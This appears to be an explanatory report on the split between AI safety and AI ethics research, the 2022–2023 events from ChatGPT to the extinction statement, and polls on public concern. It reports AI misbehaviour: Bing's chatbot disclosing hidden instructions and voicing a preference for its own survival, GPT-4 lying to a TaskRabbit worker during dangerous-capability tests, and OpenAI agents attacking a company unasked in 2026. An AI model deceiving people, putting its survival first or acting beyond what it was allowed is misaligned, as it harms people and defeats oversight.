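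Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job against a specification, but nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore advise researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead of AGI. MIRI shared their doubt about testing but wanted a better theory instead. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by other researchers, also argues against AGI as a goal, partly because nobody agrees on what the term means.

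### Testing the distraction charge

Only the first charge has had a direct experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups.

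Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than people who had read nothing.

On the whole, the extinction headlines did not distract participants from AI's immediate harms. The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly raised the ratings for immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

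One exception came in the second study, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because some effects will appear by chance in so many tests, they corrected for the number. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third study estimated a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

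This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could give every danger a high rating, while newspapers, parliamentary committees and foundations have limited space, time and money, and the critics were worried about these limits too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result for individuals but leaving open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also answered immediately after a single reading, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

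The growth of safety funding also doesn't show whether safety work took money from ethics work, because the field's main donors might never have paid for research on biased courts. Public budgets would provide a better test. A researcher could find agencies that began to fund work on catastrophic risk and check whether, in the following years, they cut funding for work on discrimination more than similar agencies that did not.

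### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division from research papers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those with both, 9.5% of the total, as mixed. They gave each author one of the same labels based on all of that author's papers, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

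Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations, counted as lines between authors, join two safety authors or two ethics authors. Of the lines involving a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author. The corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2%.

The three percentages reveal how the study handled mixed authors. For every 100 lines between the camps, 73.5% implies about 277 lines within safety, and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics. The share within a camp is then:

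*(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831*

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation cannot have included a third category. Yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller cannot have left them out, because any paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed. They must therefore have placed mixed authors in one camp or the other, by a rule they do not state. Many of the people counted as staying within their camp had published on both subjects.

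Even so, 83% of the lines between co-authors stay within one camp, compared with about 51% if the same authors had chosen partners without regard to camp. Part of that gap results from how authors are labeled. Their labels come from their papers, so two people who usually write together will usually get the same label.

The study's other results show a weaker division than the word "schism" suggests. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five links, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, but this dependence on a few people is only slightly greater than in the shuffled network, where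 the figure is 53%. The evidence supports a real but moderate division, with many more people on both sides of it than the 83.1% figure implies.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground in what the two fields study. They compared 1,770 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of 35 laboratories and research groups. They sorted the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts. Both fields worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but often with different aims. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that would let people challenge a decision after a system had failed them, while safety researchers wanted to find faults before they did harm. Ethics researchers also often involved affected people in the research, which safety researchers almost never did.

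The language of the safety papers has also moved closer to that of the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make all papers sound alike. One of them sorted all the papers, so another reader might have drawn the categories differently.

They recommend working together on shared problems while stating openly where the fields cannot agree. Roytburg and Miller make more specific suggestions, including a benchmark that requires a model both to resist misuse and to treat different groups fairly. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had already described one joint effort at a Stanford workshop, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. A model was trained on a constitution that members of the public had helped to write, and it did modestly better on tests of bias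 than one trained on the researchers' own version.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a conference for both groups. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly from attendees of this conference. Even in this sample, which should favour people willing to engage with the other group, technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and valued studies with human participants less.

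### How broad should "AI safety" be?

Some philosophers think the division begins with how "AI safety" is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, research on biased hiring programs would belong to the field as much as research on loss of control. They compare this with two narrower definitions they find in use. One limits the field to catastrophic risks, mainly from future systems. The other makes it a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments and much work on policy.

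Supporters of a broad definition of AI safety, as research that aims to prevent harm from AI, give two reasons for it. The definition explains why philosophy about power-seeking machines and technical work on detecting unusual inputs belong to one field, since both aim to prevent harm. It could also reduce harm in practice, because the boundaries of a field influence which projects get priority and which experts advise governments. The definition still leaves out some AI ethics research, such as work on whether a company has a legitimate right to make certain decisions or on justice for people already harmed, because that work does not mainly aim to prevent harm.

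The community has tried a broad name before, and according to David Krueger, people who cared about extinction later wanted a narrower one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for catastrophic risks under any name, and want people to judge each project on its merits. But the two camps disagree about how to judge those merits, because they differ in how they weigh a certain harm to some people now against an uncertain harm to everyone later. A common name would bring them into the same meetings but would not resolve that disagreement.

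Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some use in leaving the term "safety" vague, because groups that define it differently can still work together. The vagueness causes trouble when a government has to write a rule. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, safety included protection from discrimination, while a 2024 California bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

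## From ChatGPT to the extinction statement, November 2022 to May 2023

Until the end of 2022, most people who argued about AI safety and AI ethics worked in one of those fields. That began to change in November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which its staff did not expect many people to use. Six months later, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI.

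### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview to collect users' comments, and described it as a sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). The company trained it with RLHF, as it had with InstructGPT, but used conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early in 2022, so much of what ChatGPT could do was already possible months before its release.

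ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly in who could use it. GPT-3 mostly served programmers, who paid for the text it produced and had to learn how to phrase a request. With ChatGPT, anyone could type a question into a web page in ordinary words, object to the answer and ask again. ChatGPT was also harder to mislead than InstructGPT, a related OpenAI model. When OpenAI asked both about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit.

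OpenAI openly acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, could fail to answer a question and then answer it correctly when the user reworded it, and sometimes followed harmful instructions.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many employees missed it, including some who worked on safety, according to an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023). Some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's leaders announced a million users within five days. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found no source for the million except a tweet by Sam Altman, who had a product to promote, but saw no strong reason to doubt it.

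The more famous figure of 100 million users is less reliable. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the bank UBS's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic from outside the sites it measures. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) gave UBS's figure as 123 million.

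Two people who knew the figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* puts January's traffic at 616 million visits, or about 20 million a day, four times as many. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the insiders' figures more because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions. Korzekwa thought ChatGPT had probably not broken the record for fastest growth anyway, because Pokémon GO had grown faster.

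Even 30 million users in two months was remarkable for a product without an advertising campaign, and use kept growing. *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) collects OpenAI's own figures, which imply about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 200 million in August 2024.

The New York Times also reported that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. ChatGPT's success put pressure on those companies. Managers at Google declared a "code red", moved staff to AI projects and set up a faster review for new products. Microsoft, which had already invested in OpenAI, decided to put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing.

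### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Within days testers were posting strange conversations. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney. When he later asked what it thought of him, it called him a threat to its security and wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On 14 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. It wrote that it loved him and wanted to be alive and free of its rules, and it repeatedly told him that he was unhappily married. He published the whole transcript two days later. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per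 conversation, saying that long sessions could confuse the model.

These transcripts are poor evidence that the chatbot wanted anything. A language model continues a text plausibly, and its training text contains many stories about machines that fall in love or rebel. Roose had also prompted the darker passages by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", a term from the psychologist Carl Jung. The chatbot had no means of carrying out its threats.

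The conversations are better evidence about Microsoft, which had released a system without foreseeing how it would behave. No single line of code had produced the declaration of love, so engineers could not fix the problem by deleting one. They could only keep conversations short until they had trained the model further. For people who had worried for years that competition would lead companies to skip precautions, this was an early and fairly harmless example.

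### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company reported that the model had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated US bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez of MIT later found that this comparison overstated GPT-4's performance because it relied partly on a February sitting, which attracts many people who have already failed. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. This was still a large improvement within a single generation of models, and people outside the field could understand an exam result more easily than a technical benchmark.

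OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training data or how it had built the model, citing competition and safety. But it did let the Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit, test early versions for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano had founded the center after leaving OpenAI in 2021, and its evaluation team later became METR. The team examined whether the model could keep itself running without human help by acquiring money and computing power, copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They concluded that the versions they tested could not do this reliably.

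In one exercise, with some guidance from a researcher, the model asked a person on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. The episode became famous, though it is stronger evidence of what a model will write to finish a task than of independent scheming. The negative result was also limited, because the team did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further for the tasks, which might have revealed more.

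Anthropic released Claude on the day GPT-4 came out, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. On 22 March researchers at Microsoft, which was selling access to GPT-4, argued in the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter responding to this race, is also dated 22 March, although it became public about a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders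 to audit, so that systems that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had also organised the 2015 letter, which asked for research and named no danger. In the new letter, its staff asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and cited the Microsoft paper as evidence that machines were beginning to compete with people at general tasks. They also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. They agreed, and wrote that this point had already come.

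Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but suggested that a limit on the computing power used in training could serve as the test. They answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short. They also thought the companies might welcome a pause that bound all of them.

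Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. So did some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but nobody from OpenAI, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The letter cited the paper "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors rejected the letter within days. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected because he expected exaggerated fears to make companies restrict access to their models, which would make it harder for outsiders to find and fix security faults.

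False signatures did the letter more immediate harm. FLI had shared the text under embargo, but someone posted it on social media before staff were ready to check the names submitted through the online form. For a time the list included Sam Altman, even though the letter called on his own company to stop. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, reported that Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule had also been listed by mistake, and an FLI director confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Gates were fake. Commenters on the LessWrong post *FLI open letter* noticed an entry for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China" and learned that Yann LeCun of Meta had not signed either. FLI removed the false names and stopped publishing new ones until it had verified them. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

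### What the signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter what they had meant by signing, as GiveWell had once wondered about the 2015 letter. For *Why They're Worried*, they wrote to 143 signatories, received answers from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Hardly any had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read it all.

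People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to this. Some were addressing regulators or the public. Others hoped to help the developers, who could not slow down alone without falling behind competitors. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many signatories were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power than about extinction.

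The sample is small, the paper was a class project without peer review, and people who answered the email may differ from those who ignored it. The paper is still the best available evidence of what the signatures meant, and it suggests that journalists misread many of them by treating them as support for a pause or as predictions of doom.

No major laboratory announced the pause that the letter requested, and in May Google said that it was already training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Altman said in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. Fortune (2023) reported that by July he was presenting the company as a way to prevent human extinction. Reiner believed that the letter had slowed the companies somewhat, but admitted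 that nobody could know.

As a bid for attention, it succeeded. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered it, and it made room for more radical proposals.

### Yudkowsky in *Time*

On 29 March *Time* published Eliezer Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track sales of specialised chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at the risk of a wider war.

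Critics accused him of advocating violence. He replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement like any other law, not attacks by individuals. His proposal followed from his premises, but few people shared his near-certainty about them.

The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die, and she laughed. In *Facing AI extinction*, a *New Scientist* article, Krueger (2023) used the incident to ask why so few AI researchers were speaking up. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he entered the field in about 2013, human extinction was almost taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would harm their careers. Yudkowsky's warning was easy to laugh at because he had no degree and no position in the field.

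### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, was leaving Google, where he had worked for a decade. Hinton had helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors before he left the company. He said Google had been careful with its technology until Microsoft's new Bing forced it to compete.

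Hinton had long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer program, and that making neural networks more like brains would therefore improve them. By early 2023 he suspected that some programs learned better than the brain.

The first was efficiency. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton guessed that the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored hundreds of times as many facts as any one person. If a model could store so much more with a hundredth of the connections, its method of learning might be better than the brain's.

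The second was copying. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network on different computers and let each learn from different data. Because the copies have the same structure, the engineers can combine the changes in their connections, so every copy gains what each has learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into sentences, which is very slow.

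Geoffrey Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He now estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. AIwire (2023) quoted him as saying, "These things are getting smarter than us."

These arguments fall within Hinton's expertise and support the claim that digital systems could overtake people, but they do not show that such systems would do harm. For that he relied on the older argument that gaining control is useful for almost any goal, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Hinton had no special authority on that question, though he had given up a senior post to talk about it and said part of him regretted his life's work.

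Bengio's view changed in the same months, after he had used ChatGPT. He later told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. He already knew the arguments about loss of control. Krueger, who had come to Montreal to study under him, had been raising the subject for years, and Bengio had read Russell's book on it. He later wrote that he had looked away, perhaps because people want to feel good about their work.

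Both men had signed the 2015 letter. Their change of mind eight years later supports the guess that many of its first signatories had endorsed useful research in general, without thinking much about losing control of AI.

### The extinction statement

Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had already started work on a statement for people who shared the worry but had not said so publicly. He told the Canadian committee that he had initiated it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the signatures and published the statement on 30 May 2023.

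The statement is a single sentence. The signatories agreed that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The extinction statement had only 22 words because the signatories did not agree on much else. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that he had not wanted to add a menu of "30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then spread to the leading AI companies, where employees began to sign it.

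The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a further reason for the format. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously, meaning that each person knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet if she believes she is almost alone. A list of respected names removes that reason for silence, even if it changes nobody's opinion. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for people who had spoken only in private.

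More than 350 people had signed the statement by the first day, and more than 500 by September, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. Because FLI's letter had carried false signatures, including Bill Gates's, CAIS confirmed each one by email or in person. Hinton and Bengio were first on the list, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed. Other signatories included Russell, Peter Norvig, Gates himself, professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a former president of Estonia, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons.

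Two other signatories show how far opinion had moved. Eric Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had chaired the AAAI panel whose 2009 report described overall scepticism about losing control of AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh later co-wrote one of the studies that looked for common ground between AI safety and AI ethics.

The company leaders had not signed the pause letter. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman had criticised that letter for lacking nuance, and that a 22-word statement had little room for more. The more obvious difference is that the pause letter asked the companies to stop something, whereas the new statement left them free to continue, so signing it did not show what they would give up to reduce the risk. The signatures were not necessarily insincere, since Altman, Amodei and Shane Legg of DeepMind had all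 written about the danger years before they had products to sell.

The extinction statement also gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign it in good conscience. Unlike in 2015, the signatories clearly had a particular danger in mind, but it was unclear how likely they thought it was and what they wanted done about it.

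One signatory later wrote, in a comment on the CAIS announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, that ChatGPT had made it respectable to say that AI could become very capable, and that the statement had done the same for the risk of extinction. He had signed the statement himself, but the sequence of events supports him. In March the press secretary had laughed at a question about everyone dying. In May the heads of the companies building the technology met President Biden to discuss regulation, and by the end of the month they had endorsed the concern in writing. Krueger, however, said in Mattila's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments.

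### The sceptics' objections

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta wanted to release its models openly, which strict rules might have prevented. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, taught machine learning to millions online and invested in AI start-ups. Both men had interests in the debate, as did the company leaders on the other side, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

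LeCun first argued that current systems were too limited to worry about. He said that language models learned from text alone, could not plan, and understood the physical world less well than a cat. He compared trying to make superintelligence safe in 2023 to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1930, before anyone had built a jet engine. The argument was stronger then than it is now, because models have since become much better at reasoning and at carrying out long tasks. It also did not contradict the statement, which was about future systems. It did raise the fair question of whether early work is useful, which critics had also asked about MIRI's mathematics.

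LeCun also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. People seek power over each other because they evolved as social animals, he said, but a machine would have whatever goals its designers gave it, including fixed limits to keep it safe. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with no wish to dominate could still seek power because power helps it achieve most goals. LeCun answered that engineers would build in the limits, which assumes they know how. The Bing episode showed that Microsoft did not know how in early 2023. OpenAI's agents, which broke into another company's systems in July 2026, are stronger evidence, because the agents took action and nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

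Ng found the arguments for extinction risk vague. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), a letter to his readers in the week after the statement, he expressed respect for many of the signatories but did not see how AI could cause extinction. He later said that the arguments came down to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth would never lead aliens here to wipe people out. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, agreed with reducing the risk but thought that anyone who used a word as alarming as "extinction" should explain what they meant.

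People who believe the warnings often answer that a novice who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This explains why the warnings lack detail, but the comparison holds only if the machine will be an opponent, which is the point in dispute. Bengio tried to give a fuller argument in an essay a week before the statement. He argued that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle match them. He added that computers have advantages in speed, memory and copying, so a machine that learned as well as a person would soon have learned more. In his view, it could become dangerous if someone gave it goals that did not fully include human welfare.

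In his interview with Mattila, Krueger attributed the danger more to competition than to a single rebellious machine. Companies and armies that let AI make their decisions would defeat those that did not, until AI controlled factories, weapons and the food supply. People would then survive only if the systems continued to provide for them. Mattila objected that many poor regions have resisted technology for decades, and that those who want governments to restrict software should bear the burden of proof. Krueger replied that people who refuse AI will lose power to those who adopt it.

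These accounts partly meet Ng's demand for a mechanism. They set out steps that a critic can dispute one at a time, but several of the steps are predictions about machines and societies that do not exist yet, so nobody can test them directly. When Ng and Hinton discussed the question in June 2023, they agreed that models like GPT-4 understand the world to some extent, and that AI scientists ought to work towards a shared view of the risks, as climate scientists had.

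Ng also saw AI as part of the solution to what he considered real threats to human survival, such as pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so he wanted it to develop faster. If he is right, delaying AI also delays progress against those threats. FLI's proposal limited this effect by pausing only the few largest training runs, although those might also produce the most useful systems. Whether delay is riskier than continuing depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and experts still disagreed widely about that.

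### What became of the call to slow down

The six months that FLI had asked for ended in September 2023 without a pause. Its next large appeal, a statement published in the autumn of 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed, although the first two had signed the extinction statement and Musk had signed the pause letter.

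In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents carried out their attack, employees within the industry also called for a slowdown in a published letter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in early September that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such warnings as a safety alarm, as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had told passengers that the next model had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

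On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

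Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they cannot make its competitors stop. The parts of Amodei's plan that would slow development depend on agreement between rivals or action by governments, as did the pause proposed in 2023.

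## What polls, surveys and news coverage show about the rise in concern

In January 2023 Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In early April YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. In May 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. The nine-point fall and the fifteen-point rise within six weeks probably reflect differences in the pollsters' questions more than changes in worry. To measure a rise, the same pollster has to ask the same question before and after it.

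### The jump in Pew's series

The Pew Research Center in Washington has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, leaving out the 1% or 2% who did not answer:

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
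| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost the whole rise came in the eight months after December 2022. Most of it came from the middle group, which shrank by ten points, while the excited group shrank by five. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, and 11,201 people answered in August 2023, so a 14-point change is far too large to be chance. The wording was slightly different in 2021, which affects only the first row, because Pew explained AI before asking the question, as programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech.

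A second repeated poll found a similar trend. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found that the share of people with positive views of AI fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023, although people reported knowing no more about AI and encountering it no more often in daily life.

Pew's series measures general unease about AI, because its question does not mention extinction or loss of control. Someone who dislikes automated customer service and someone who expects a machine takeover can both choose "more concerned".

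### Worry about human survival

Monmouth's pollsters telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and 805 between 26 and 30 January 2023. Both times they asked, in the same words, how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
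| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

In Monmouth's polls, the share of respondents worried about AI rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 points in 2023, which gives a margin of about 6.5 points on the change. Monmouth adjusted only the 2023 margin for the way it drew the sample. If both were adjusted, the margin on the change would be nearly 8 points, still less than the 11-point rise.

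Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. By January 2023, Americans had become more worried about this one danger but not about AI in general.

The order of the questions may explain some of the change. In 2015 the question about human existence followed a list of possible uses of AI, such as armed drones. In 2023 the interviewers also asked about ChatGPT and students who cheat, and just before the question about human existence they asked whether AI needs a federal regulator like the one for medicines. People who have just considered that may be more willing to call AI dangerous.

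### How much people had heard

Both pollsters also asked people how much they had heard about AI, which is a rough guide to how much news coverage reached them. In Monmouth's polls, the share who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in January 2023, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, 33% had heard a lot about AI by August 2023, up seven points from December 2022.

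These are people's own impressions, and they cover stories about homework as well as stories about extinction. A weekly count of articles or web searches on extinction risk would be more useful here, because one could compare it with the dates of the open letters.

The polls offer little evidence that news coverage caused the worry. In both years, Monmouth found that people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about human existence as people who had heard little. Awareness grew fastest among adults under 35, from 12% to 45%, but their worry rose by only 4 points, compared with 12 in each of the older groups. The 2023 poll included only about 225 people under 35, so the gap could be due to chance.

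In Pew's surveys, the share of people concerned about AI rose in eight months from 31% to 47% among those who had heard a lot about it, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were still less concerned, so growing awareness alone cannot explain the rise, and what people heard about AI, or how they interpreted it, had changed.

### What AI researchers expect

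AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group interested in existential risk, has run four surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace. It invites researchers who have published at leading venues, using two venues in 2016 and 2022 and six since 2023. In the first surveys, researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts later asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

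| Year of fieldwork | Researchers | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the 2016 median, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the 2022 one. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports them in detail. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, which had a lower median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes and a mean of 7%.

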